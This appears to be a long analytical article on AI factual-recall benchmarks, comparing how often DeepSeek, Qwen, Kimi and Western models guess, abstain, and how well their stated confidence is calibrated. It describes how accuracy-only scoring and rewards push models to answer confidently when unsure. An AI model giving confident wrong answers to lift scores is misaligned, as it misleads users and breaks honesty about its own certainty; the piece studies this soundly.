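Size doesn't seem to determine how often a model declines to answer. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that, in the first AA-Omniscience results, accuracy tracked model size but the hallucination rate did not. Similarly, the two V4 models differ greatly in size, but their hallucination rates are only two points apart. If models guessed because they lacked stored facts, the larger V4 model should have guessed noticeably less.

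Guessing could account for much of DeepSeek's low score. If V4-Pro had kept all its right answers but had K2.6's hallucination rate of 39%, it would have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and had a net score of about +21 (both calculated), almost the same as GPT-5.5's +20 in April. The +21 is an upper limit, since a model that declined more often would almost certainly lose some right answers too. Even so, V4-Pro's negative score is compatible with knowing a great deal.

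But a wrong answer isn't always a guess. Someone who confidently misremembers a date isn't guessing. In its Qwen report, Artificial Analysis says the hallucination rate measures how often a model answers when it should have refused or admitted that it didn't know. However, the formula counts every wrong answer, including those the model had good reason to believe. AA-Omniscience scores can't show whether V4-Pro answered 97% of the questions because it was willing to answer with very little confidence or because it was confident about answers that turned out to be wrong. It got fewer than half of its answers right, so in the second case it must have been badly overconfident.

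### When a guess pays

If these models do guess more, the way most tests award points may be one reason, because it rewards answering even when the answer is unlikely to be correct.

Let p be the chance that the model's best answer is right. A right answer earns one point, a wrong one costs w points and an abstention earns nothing. The expected gain from answering instead of declining is

$$p - w(1 - p) = (1 + w)p - w,$$

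which is positive when

$$p > \frac{w}{1 + w}.$$

Plain accuracy has no penalty for mistakes (w = 0), so any chance of being right makes answering raise the expected score. Under the net score (w = 1), the expected gain is 2p − 1, which is positive only above 50% confidence. A penalty of a quarter of a point puts the threshold at 20%, and a penalty of three points puts it at 75%. A tester who wants answers only above some confidence level t should deduct t / (1 − t) points for each mistake.

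The same change in behavior can look like progress or failure depending on which of these thresholds is used. Suppose K2.6 had answered all the questions it declined and got a tenth of them right. Its accuracy would have risen by about four points, to 37%, while its net score would have fallen by about 33 points (both calculated). A developer who looked only at accuracy would have preferred this version to the one Moonshot released.

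A composite score can set a threshold that isn't obvious from its weights. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines several tests into one figure. According to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, AA-Omniscience accuracy makes up 10% of version 5.0 of the index, and the non-hallucination rate, which is one minus the hallucination rate, makes up 5%. This looks like an invitation to guess, since accuracy counts twice as much. But the hallucination rate has a smaller denominator than accuracy, so a single wrong answer moves it further than a single right answer moves accuracy. Taking both effects into account, answering one more question raises the index only if

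$$p > \frac{1}{2(1 - A) + (1 - H)}.$$

The threshold is about 51% for a model with K2.6's accuracy and hallucination rate, and about 84% for one with V4-Pro's (both calculated, using their v1 scores as examples). So the current index creates a strong incentive to make a model like V4-Pro guess less. But the index can't have influenced the April models, because its current version, 5.0, uses AA-Omniscience v1.1, which didn't exist until October.

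### How a model could learn to guess

The best-known explanation of why models guess is OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), which compares a language model to a student taking an exam on which a blank answer earns nothing. According to the paper, a model learns to produce likely text during pretraining, and it often cannot distinguish the true version of a rarely mentioned fact from equally plausible false ones, so some errors are to be expected. Post-training could teach the model to express uncertainty in such cases, but most prominent tests give an abstention no more credit than a mistake. Developers who try to improve their scores therefore end up with models that guess.

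Artificial Analysis (2025) used much the same reasoning to justify AA-Omniscience, arguing that rewarding right answers without penalizing wrong ones encourages models "(and the labs training them)" to attempt every question.

An example shows how this could work in reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model generates replies and receives a reward for each. One common form compares the rewards of several replies to the same question, then makes replies with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a model generates ten replies to a question it rarely answers correctly. One is a guess that happens to be right, seven are wrong guesses and two decline to answer.

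| Reply | Number of replies | Reward under accuracy | Difference from average | Reward under net score | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 1 | +0.9 | 1 | +1.6 |
| Wrong | 7 | 0 | −0.1 | −1 | −0.4 |
| Declines | 2 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | +0.6 |

When the reward is accuracy, the average reward is 0.1, and training discourages "I don't know" and wrong answers equally, encouraging only correct guesses. When the reward is the net score, the average is −0.6, so declining scores above average and becomes more likely, as does the right answer.

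If this happens over thousands of questions, the model will learn some of the answers. Those answers won't help it with questions about other obscure facts, but the habit of answering will probably carry over.

Developers can also encourage guessing without using a fact test in training. They usually produce many versions of a model before choosing one to release. If they compare these versions by accuracy, those that guess more have an advantage.

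### The evidence about training

There is little direct evidence that DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot trained or selected their models in this way. DeepSeek reported only accuracy for V4 on SimpleQA Verified, but that doesn't show that it trained V4 on accuracy alone, and it may have tracked wrong answers internally.

The known outline of V4's training doesn't settle whether the model guesses more. According to *DeepSeek-V4-Pro Gets Refreshed*, DeepSeek made ten copies of the model and trained each on a different domain, using worked examples and reinforcement learning. It then trained a new copy to imitate the outputs of all ten. The outline doesn't include the reward for saying "I don't know" during reinforcement learning, which would be the crucial detail. DeepSeek disclosed neither the new training data nor the methods for the August revision, V4-Pro-0813.

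The case therefore rests on an inference from behavior. A model that declines at most 3% of questions, even when the prompt tells it to decline if it doesn't know, is what training on accuracy alone should produce. But a developer could get the same result by never teaching the model to decline. The habit could also come from training on other tasks, such as programming, where a failed attempt usually does little harm because the user can run the code and see that it doesn't work. Artificial Analysis itself accepts that attempts that might not work can be useful in programming. If most of V4's reinforcement learning involved tasks of this kind, the model may have learned to always try something and then done the same with factual questions. DeepSeek could test whether the reward is responsible by training two versions that differ only in the reward for abstaining.

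A larger gap in the incentive argument is that it applies to every developer, so by itself it can't explain why DeepSeek's models guess more than Moonshot's. When Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025, all but three of the models it tested gave more wrong answers than right ones, so guessing was normal. Moonshot faced the same public tests as DeepSeek, yet K2.6's hallucination rate was well below the 65% rate of its predecessor, K2.5. Moonshot must have done something that counteracted the incentive, or DeepSeek must have done something that strengthened it.

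Moonshot measures how often its models invent answers. News.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that when Moonshot launched that model in October 2026, it claimed an error rate of 8.3% on a hallucination test, down from 23.4% for K3. No outside group had checked this result at the time. The claim still shows that Moonshot treats fewer invented answers as a selling point, which gives it a reason to train for abstention that accuracy scores don't provide.

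### The case for answering anyway

A developer could accept everything so far and still defend a model that guesses. The net score gives equal weight to the harm of a wrong answer and the benefit of a right one, but the actual harm depends on what the user does with the answer. A user who checks a wrong answer loses only the time spent checking. A guessed name or number can also be a useful starting point, since confirming a suggested answer is often easier than searching from scratch.

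The April and February figures show how much this matters. The table gives each model's total for 100 questions under different penalties for a wrong answer, with one point for each right answer. The totals for a one-point penalty are published scores, and the rest are calculated.

| Cost of a wrong answer | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3.5-397B | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +38 | +24 | +30 |
| 0.5 | +17 | −1 | +20 |
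| 1 | −10 | −32 | +6 |
| 3 | −117 | −155 | −45 |

V4-Pro is the most useful of the three if the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 0.4 points, and K2.6 is better above that. A programmer who asks which error a line of JavaScript produces can check the answer in a few seconds by running the line, so V4-Pro's ten extra right answers are worth having. At a penalty of three points, all three models do worse than no model at all, and abstaining only reduces K2.6's losses. Guessing is harder to defend for Qwen3.5-397B, which scores below K2.6 at every penalty because it gives fewer right answers and more wrong ones.

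Heavy abstention can withhold right answers, a loss the net score doesn't show directly. If K2.6 knew the answers to a tenth of the questions it declined, it withheld about four right answers per 100 questions. A program that declined every question would outscore V4-Pro by ten points, but people who check what they read would be worse off with it, because they would lose the 43 right answers V4-Pro gives per 100 questions.

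This defence holds only if users know when to check. V4-Pro answers about 97 of every 100 questions and gets more than half of those answers wrong. If it states them all in the same tone, a user has to check every one. Many people won't, and software that passes the answer straight to another program may have no way to do so. A model could avoid this by saying it isn't sure and then giving its best suggestion. Jackson and colleagues' grading rules allow for this, since such a reply can count as not attempted, which carries no penalty.

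The AA-Omniscience prompt asks for only the answer, which may discourage such replies, so V4-Pro might hedge more in ordinary conversation. But the prompt also tells the model to say when it doesn't know, and K2.6 followed that instruction much more often than V4-Pro did. Uncertain answers can help users who check them, but the model should still say that they are uncertain.

### The latest standings

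All three developers have released newer models since April. The table lists the latest AA-Omniscience scores that Artificial Analysis confirms for each family. Rows for v1 are not comparable with rows for v1.1, and a dash marks an unconfirmed figure.

| Model | Reasoning setting | Date | Benchmark version | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Max | July 2026 | v1 | 46% | 51% | +18 |
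| Kimi K3 | Low | October 2026 or later | v1.1 | 42.4% | 76.6% (calculated) | −2 (calculated) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | – | October 2026 (release) | – | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | – | August 2026 (release) | – | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Max | September 2026 (release) | v1 | – | – | −5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Reasoning | February 2026 | v1 | 30% | 88% | −32 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | – | August 2026 | – | – | – | – |

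At its Max setting, Kimi K3 declined or partly answered about 26% of the v1 questions (calculated), far more than V4-Pro or Qwen3.5-397B. Its low-effort result on v1.1 is much less favorable. Artificial Analysis gives a non-hallucination rate of 23.44%, which means K3 got 44% of the questions wrong and declined or partly answered only about 14% (both calculated). Less reasoning may make K3 more likely to guess, but the questions also changed, so these two results can't show how much each change contributed.

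K3's weights are now public, but Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* recommends the newer K3.1 Pro instead. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro through its paid service on 23 October and published the weights in early November, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot claims an error rate of 8.3% for K3.1 Pro on an unnamed test, but this figure doesn't belong in the hallucination column. K3's rate on the same test was 23.4%, less than half its 51% on AA-Omniscience v1, so either the questions or the formula must be quite different.

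DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters and public weights under the MIT licence. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Reasoning, Max Effort) vs. Grok 4.5 (high)* gives it a net score of −5, five points above V4-Pro's in April. To score higher, it must recall more facts than V4-Pro did in April, guess less, or both. If it still had V4-Pro's hallucination rate of 94%, its accuracy would have to be about 46%, higher than V4-Pro's despite having about a third as many parameters. If its accuracy were the same as V4-Pro's, its hallucination rate would be about 85%. These figures are calculated.

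V4-Pro-0813 has the same size and architecture as the April model. DeepSeek said the update improved its agentic skills, meaning its ability to carry out longer tasks with tools, but did not specify what had changed. The new model may therefore store about as many facts as the April one, but its hallucination rate could still differ, since DeepSeek's July update of V4-Flash reduced that model's rate to 84% without changing its accuracy.

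Qwen's latest confirmed score is the oldest in the table. The software developer Simon Willison noted in August that Qwen3.8-27B had reached 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The index mostly covers skills other than factual recall, so a model with only 27 billion parameters could do well on it while recalling few obscure facts. The overall score also doesn't show how often a model guesses.

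## The view that these models judge their own knowledge worse

On this view, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models are worse than the leading closed models at distinguishing questions they can answer correctly from those they can't. V4-Pro's many wrong answers may be guesses, or the model may be highly confident in them, and this view favors the second explanation. If it is right, an instruction to decline when unsure would do little good, because the models' confidence would seldom be low, or would be low on the wrong questions. Testing this requires direct measurements of confidence.

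### Three ways to read a model's confidence

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a percentage along with its answer. This works with any model and takes almost no extra compute. But the percentage is generated text, and it may have little to do with how likely the answer is to be right. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites earlier research showing that chat models are often overconfident unless specially trained. In its own multi-turn tests, the stated confidence of the open-weight Qwen2.5-7B changed mainly with the number of turns, not with the evidence. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) used SimpleQA's confidence prompt and found high percentages on wrong answers across model families. When a model declined to answer, its percentage was almost always near zero, which added little to the refusal.

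A second way is to read the probability the model assigns to its answer. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. Testers often take the geometric mean instead, so that length alone doesn't lower an answer's score. In a variant called P(True), the tester shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and reads the probability of the word "True". *Not One Belief* found that P(True) ranked correct answers well.

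Both versions need token probabilities. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read them, but closed services often withhold them. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) could use token probabilities for Meta's open-weight Llama 3 8B but not for GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Comparisons between open and closed models therefore mostly rely on stated percentages.

The third way, which Wei and colleagues also used on SimpleQA, is to ask the same question many times and count how often the model gives the same answer. This doesn't require access to the model's weights or token probabilities, but ten replies cost ten times as much as one. Agreement can also mislead, because a model that has thoroughly learned a false date will repeat it every time, while one that has learned several correct answers may alternate between them.

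These methods can give very different results for the same model, so a claim that a model is badly calibrated is incomplete unless it names the method. One model in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) stated 96% confidence on average for questions with a single correct answer, but its average confidence was only 36% when measured from its repeated answers. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) used all three single-reply methods on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model rating the emotional intensity of texts. The calibration error was 33% with token probabilities, 46% with stated confidence and 82% with P(True).

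### A badly calibrated model that discriminates well

For *n* answers grouped by confidence, with *n_b* of them in group *b*, the expected calibration error (ECE) is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{confidence}_b - \text{accuracy}_b\right|.$$

Some tests use the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which gives large gaps more weight by squaring the gaps before averaging them and then taking the square root. The Brier score is calculated without groups, as the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer and the outcome, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A lower score is better, and both calibration and discrimination affect it.

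Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 right. It states 95% confidence in 45 answers, of which 36 are right, and 80% in the other 55, of which only 4 are right. Its ECE is

$$0.45 \times |0.95 - 0.80| + 0.55 \times |0.80 - 0.073| \approx 0.47.$$

AUROC compares each of the 40 right answers with each of the 60 wrong ones, which makes 2,400 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 36 × 51 = 1,836 pairs. The two are tied in another 528, and each tie counts as half. The AUROC is (1,836 + 264) / 2,400, or 87.5%.

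The table compares this model with one that also gets 40 answers right but states 40% confidence every time. All the figures are invented or calculated from invented ones.

| Model | ECE | RMS calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States 95% or 80% | 47% | 55% | 0.41 | 87.5% |
| Always states 40% | 0% | 0% | 0.24 | 50% |

The overconfident model is much worse on every measure except AUROC, but its confidence is more useful for choosing which answers to trust, because it separates most of the right answers from the wrong ones. A user who kept only the answers with confidence above 90% would have 45 answers, 80% of them right. But if the tester told the model to answer only when at least half sure, it would answer all 100 questions, because its confidence never falls below 80%, and its hallucination rate would be 100%.

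In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) produced a milder version of this with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open-weight Qwen model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's reasoning. They removed phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" from the model's working and asked it again for an answer and its confidence. On TriviaQA, its ECE rose from 4.2% to 10.9%, but its AUROC also rose, from 78% to 84%. After the edit, the model stated 95% or 65% almost every time, and its answers at 95% were generally right while those at 65% generally weren't.

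Calibration error also differs from a hallucination rate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that a model has no calibration error if it answers every question wrongly and always states 0% confidence.

### Comparisons on Humanity's Last Exam

The longest series of comparisons comes from *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions across more than a hundred subjects. Models are prompted for an explanation, an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. If a reply gives no confidence, the grader records 100%. The published calibration error is the root-mean-square (RMS) error.

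In the first results, DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest calibration error of eight models on the text-only questions, at 73% with 8.5% accuracy. OpenAI's o1 had an error of 84% with 7.8% accuracy, but the question selection worked against it. Contributors could submit an exact-answer question only if a group of models that included o1, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not R1, all answered it wrong. This removed questions o1 had answered correctly and kept those it got wrong, possibly with high confidence. The selection probably doesn't explain R1's whole lead, because R1 also had a lower error than three models outside that group, o3-mini (80%), Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (82%) and Grok 2 (89%).

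Scale AI, which helped create the exam, has since published results for newer models. Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives these figures from its leaderboard:

| Model | Weights | Date and questions | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Public | August 2025, text only | 15.5% | 76% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking-2507 | Public | August 2025, text only | 15.4% | 78% |
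| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Public | August 2025, text only | 14.0% | 78% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | Public | August 2025, text only | 4.7% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Closed | February 2026, all | 45.9% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Thinking) | Closed | February 2026, all | 34.4% | 46% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Closed | February 2026, all | 31.6% | 49% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Public | February 2026, all | 24.4% | 67% |

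In the August results, the Qwen and DeepSeek reasoning models were almost level with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in both accuracy and calibration. In the February results, however, Kimi K2.5's error was 17 to 21 points higher than that of each of the three closed models.

Part of that gap comes from K2.5's lower accuracy. A model that is wrong more often has a higher calibration error unless it also lowers its confidence. One way to allow for this is to add accuracy and calibration error, which gives the highest average confidence the model could have stated. The sum is about 91% for K2.5, 80% to 81% for Claude and GPT-5 Pro, and 96% for Gemini (all calculated). These are only upper limits, but they suggest that K2.5 was more confident than Claude and GPT-5 Pro despite being less accurate, and no more confident than Gemini.

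Accuracy doesn't determine calibration error, however. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard (August 2025) includes one model with 21.6% accuracy and a calibration error of 72%, and another with 20.3% accuracy and a calibration error of 34%.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent comparison that covers both DeepSeek and Qwen. It corrects flawed questions and reference answers in the exam and tests models on the original and corrected text-only sets. Every model received the same system prompt, and accuracy was averaged over five replies per question. The last column gives accuracy and calibration error on the corrected set.

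| Model | Weights | Accuracy, corrected set | Calibration error, original set | Calibration error, corrected set | Upper limit on average confidence (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 46.8% | 40% | 32% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 (High) | Closed | 43.3% | 45% | 36% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 38.8% | 55% | 46% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (Thinking) | Public | 36.4% | 56% | 46% | 82% |
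| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 48.2% | 56% | 49% | 97% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | Closed | 38.2% | 66% | 57% | 95% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Closed | 29.0% | 73% | 63% | 92% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 ranks in the middle of the table. Its error on the corrected set equals that of Claude Opus 4.5 and is slightly lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, although Gemini answered many more questions correctly. This does not fit well with the idea that DeepSeek models are unusually bad at judging their own answers. Still, the two best closed models had errors 10 to 14 points lower than V3.2's.

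The closed model Qwen3-Max-Thinking was about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.5, but its calibration error was 11 points higher. Zhai and colleagues all work at Alibaba, several of them on the Qwen team, so bias against Qwen is unlikely to explain the gap.

The corrections also show that faulty reference answers can make a model look overconfident. V3.2's error fell from 70% to 28% on the questions whose wording or answer Zhai and colleagues changed. Some of its apparent mistakes must have been correct answers, given with justified confidence, that the original exam marked wrong.

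Humanity's Last Exam is a limited test of factual recall because many of its questions need long derivations. A model's confidence may be well calibrated when it recalls a date but poorly calibrated when it does mathematics.

### Other measurements of DeepSeek models

*Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) asked five models for their confidence in answers about tables supplied with the questions. It tested GPT-4o on 500 questions and the others on 2,000.

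| Model | Weights | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Closed | 76.2% | 99.5% | 23.4% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed | 65.5% | 88.9% | 23.5% | 81.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Public | 69.3% | 98.5% | 29.2% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Closed | 65.6% | 95.5% | 30.0% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Public | 69.0% | 98.5% | 30.2% | 52.3% |

DeepSeek-V3's stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The same was true of GPT-4o and Llama, so the weakness isn't specific to DeepSeek. Gemini 2.5 Flash's confidence separated them much better, even though it was the least accurate of the five models.

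The study also measured confidence by giving each model the same table in several formats and checking how often its answers agreed. This reduced ECE by 45% to 63% and greatly improved AUROC for the models whose stated confidence was nearly useless. These models' answers varied more across formats on questions they were likely to get wrong, but their stated percentages didn't reflect this.

*Evaluating Hydro-Science and Engineering Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) found somewhat better calibration in DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. The open-weight model rated its confidence at 5, the maximum, on 71% of the questions. Its average rating was 4.64 for right answers and 4.15 for wrong ones. A small difference in averages can still be informative if the model almost never uses the lower half of the scale. Its accuracy rose with each rating from 3 upwards and stayed close to the line for perfect calibration,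 though the model remained slightly overconfident.

### Reasoning and stated confidence

The best evidence on closed-book questions comes from Yoon and colleagues, who compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts. They drew 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and NonambigQA, a set of factual questions with unambiguous answers. Each model worked out an answer, assessed its confidence and chose one of ten levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". All the Qwen-based models below have public weights and 32 billion parameters.

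| Model | TriviaQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | NonambigQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | 71.8% | 12.9% | 76.9% | 51.7% | 29.7% | 72.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 72.7% | 4.2% | 78.2% | 49.1% | 19.5% | 74.9% |
| OR1-Preview | 73.8% | 5.2% | 79.5% | 47.0% | 21.9% | 75.9% |
| Qwen3, non-thinking | 71.1% | 20.7% | 65.0% | 51.1% | 40.3% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3, thinking | 76.8% | 6.3% | 80.7% | 53.5% | 22.6% | 75.7% |

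R1-Distill-Qwen is the most informative case because it was slightly less accurate than Qwen2.5 Instruct on NonambigQA, yet had a 10-point lower calibration error and a higher AUROC. Its better confidence estimates therefore didn't come from higher accuracy.

The Qwen3 comparison seems even stronger, since the same model runs in both modes. However, the published results for Qwen3 in thinking mode match those for QwQ, a separate Qwen reasoning model, to three decimal places. One set may have been copied by mistake, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

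Yoon and colleagues then looked for the cause by cutting off the models' working at different points and asking for an answer each time. The reasoning models' confidence generally became more accurate as their working progressed, but the non-reasoning models' confidence did not. When they edited R1-Distill-Qwen's working to leave out alternatives and changes of direction, its ECE on TriviaQA rose from 4.2% to 16.1% and its AUROC fell from 78% to 73%. Removing only the part where the model discussed its confidence had little effect. Considering other answers seems to help the model notice that its preferred one is doubtful.

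Closed models show a similar but smaller effect. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, then worsened slightly to 0.121 at high effort. Yoon and colleagues likewise found that forcing a model to reason for longer didn't necessarily help.

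### What right-or-wrong rewards do

Developers usually train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, often rewarding only a correct final answer. That gives a model no reason to state its confidence honestly. Let *p* be the chance that its answer is right and *q* the confidence it states. The expected reward is *p*, whatever the value of *q*. If the reward instead subtracts the Brier score, the expected penalty is

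$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2,$$

which is smallest when *q* = *p*. A model with a 30% chance of being right would lose 0.21 points on average by stating 30% and 0.63 by stating 95% (calculated). *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes up the idea of rewarding calibrated behavior.

A right-or-wrong reward doesn't necessarily ruin calibration. Skywork made OR1-Preview by giving R1-Distill-Qwen further reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, so comparing the two models is a rough test. OR1-Preview's ECE was 1 to 2.4 points higher (worse) on the two fact tests, but its AUROC was also about a point higher (better) (calculated). Differences this small could be due to chance.

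Training a model to reason may change its willingness to decline more than its stated confidence. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 test of unanswerable questions, as evidence that such training can make a model worse at abstaining. This doesn't contradict Yoon and colleagues, who required an answer every time. A reasoning model could report a sensible 30% confidence when asked, yet still answer the same question when not asked how confident it is. A clean test on Qwen would compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning, recording its confidence and how often it declines.

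### A high hallucination rate is weak evidence of poor self-knowledge

Zong and colleagues show that a model's tendency to answer can be a poor guide to how well it judges its own knowledge. They tested GPT-5 mini on PopQA, which has many questions about little-known people and things. With no instruction about declining to answer, the model answered 97% of the questions, and 53% of its answers were wrong. That is a hallucination rate of about 95% (calculated), almost the same as V4-Pro's 94% on AA-Omniscience v1.

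Zong and colleagues also had GPT-5 mini state its confidence in each answer, and required a best guess whenever it first declined. When they kept only the most confident 56% of answers, the share that were wrong fell to 32%. This removed 66% of the wrong answers and kept 82% of the right ones. GPT-5 mini could therefore distinguish many of its right answers from its wrong ones, but by default it gave nearly all of both.

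V4-Pro might have the same ability, but its response to instructions is some evidence against this. When Zong and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to say "I don't know" if uncertain, it answered only 29% of the questions. AA-Omniscience gives a similar instruction, and V4-Pro still answered nearly every question, though post-training may have taught it to answer even when uncertain. A tester could find out whether V4-Pro has the ability by making it answer every AA-Omniscience question with a stated confidence and calculating the AUROC. Its weights are public, so the tester could check the result against token probabilities.

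Nor does Kimi K2.6's lower hallucination rate show that it judges its own knowledge well, since even declining at random would lower the rate.

### How far the results carry over

Very few studies compare these families with closed models on equal terms. Humanity's Last Exam, its later versions and the study of questions about tables do, but none of them isolates the recall of simple facts. Yoon and colleagues tested factual recall, but only in open-weight models. ConfidenceBench includes 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but none from China.

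Results for small Qwen models are a poor substitute for tests of the flagships. In each family that ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested, the larger model of a generation had the better Brier score. Yoon and colleagues found that the calibration benefit of reasoning grew with model size. Both results suggest that a flagship should be better calibrated than a 32-billion-parameter model on the same questions. R1-Distill-Qwen is a Qwen model trained on R1's outputs and has its own store of facts, so it is also a poor substitute for R1.

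The direction of the reasoning effect probably carries over to other models, because Yoon and colleagues also found it in models from the Chinese company Z.ai and South Korea's LG. The calibration errors themselves don't carry over, since the gap between R1-Distill-Qwen's 4.2% on TriviaQA and DeepSeek-V3.2's 46% on the corrected Humanity's Last Exam is due at least as much to the questions as to the models. The claim that V4-Pro, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5-397B judge their own knowledge unusually poorly still rests mainly on how often they answer, rather than on direct measurements of their confidence.

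## The view that Chinese origin explains little

On this view, the Chinese origin of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models explains little about their wrong answers once their size and post-training are known. A model's size largely determines how much it knows, and its developer's choices in post-training determine how often it guesses. Kimi K2.6's low hallucination rate counts against the idea of a shared national habit, and other Chinese developers provide more counterexamples. All scores below are from AA-Omniscience v1 unless marked otherwise.

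### Other Chinese developers

The hallucination rate of models from MiniMax, a company in Shanghai, has fallen and then risen. Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax M2.5* (2026) gives rates of 89% for M2, 67% for M2.1 and 88% for M2.5, which came out in February 2026. M2.1 and M2.5 are the same size, at 229 billion parameters, and similarly accurate, at 22% and 25%.

A month later, M2.7 had a rate of 34%. Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax M2.7* (2026) attributes the improvement entirely to the model declining to answer more often when it doesn't know. The scores support this, since M2.7's net score of +1 implies an accuracy of 26% (calculated), almost the same as M2.5's. A month is very little time to train a new model from scratch, so most of the change probably came from post-training.

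The Chinese company Z.ai made a change of about the same size with GLM-5 in February. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5* (2026) reports that GLM-5's hallucination rate was 56 percentage points lower than GLM-4.7's because the model abstained more often, and that the net score rose from −36 to −1. The article doesn't include either rate, but GLM-4.7's can't have been above 100%, so GLM-5's was at most 44% (calculated).

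GLM-5 is harder to interpret than M2.7 because Z.ai also changed the architecture and increased the model's size from 355 billion to 744 billion parameters and its training text from 23 trillion to 28.5 trillion tokens. These changes should have made the model more accurate, yet its accuracy seems to have fallen slightly. At the highest possible rates, 100% and 44%, the net scores imply accuracies of 32% for GLM-4.7 and 30% for GLM-5, and at lower rates the drop is larger (all calculated). The 35-point gain in net score must therefore have come from fewer wrong answers.

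Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro had a hallucination rate of 30% in March, according to Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2-Pro* (2026). At the time, the model was available only through Xiaomi's own service. Its successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, had a rate of 25% in April, the third lowest on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard. Its weights are now public, and Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro* gives its size as 1.02 trillion parameters, almost the same as K2.6's.

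### American models cover the same range

When AA-Omniscience launched in November 2025, Jackson and colleagues measured a hallucination rate of 26% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku, 64% for xAI's Grok 4 and 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5 at its high setting. The Decoder reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, released days later, had a rate of 88%, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 3 Pro Preview also had the highest accuracy of any model at the time, 53%.

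Google then made much the same change as MiniMax. By March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a rate of 50%. Its net score of +33 implies an accuracy of about 55% (calculated), close to Gemini 3 Pro Preview's 56% on the April leaderboard, so the newer model guessed far less often without being noticeably more accurate. xAI's rate fell even further, from 64% for Grok 4 to 17% for a version of Grok 4.20.

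OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the closest American counterpart to DeepSeek-V4-Pro. At its xhigh setting in April, it had the highest accuracy on the leaderboard, 57%, but a net score of only +20. Its hallucination rate, calculated from these figures, was about 86%, not far below V4-Pro's 94%. Its net score was much better than V4-Pro's mainly because it answered more questions correctly.

The table lists one recent model from each of ten developers, tested between February and April 2026. A dash means Artificial Analysis did not publish a reasoning setting with the rate.

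| Developer | Model | Setting and date | Weights | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **China** | | | | |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | –, April | Public | 25% |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.7 | Reasoning, March | Public | 34% |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | Reasoning, April | Public | 39% |
| Z.ai | GLM-5 | Reasoning, February | Public | At most 44% (calculated) |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.5-397B | Reasoning, February | Public | 88% |
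| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Max, April | Public | 94% |
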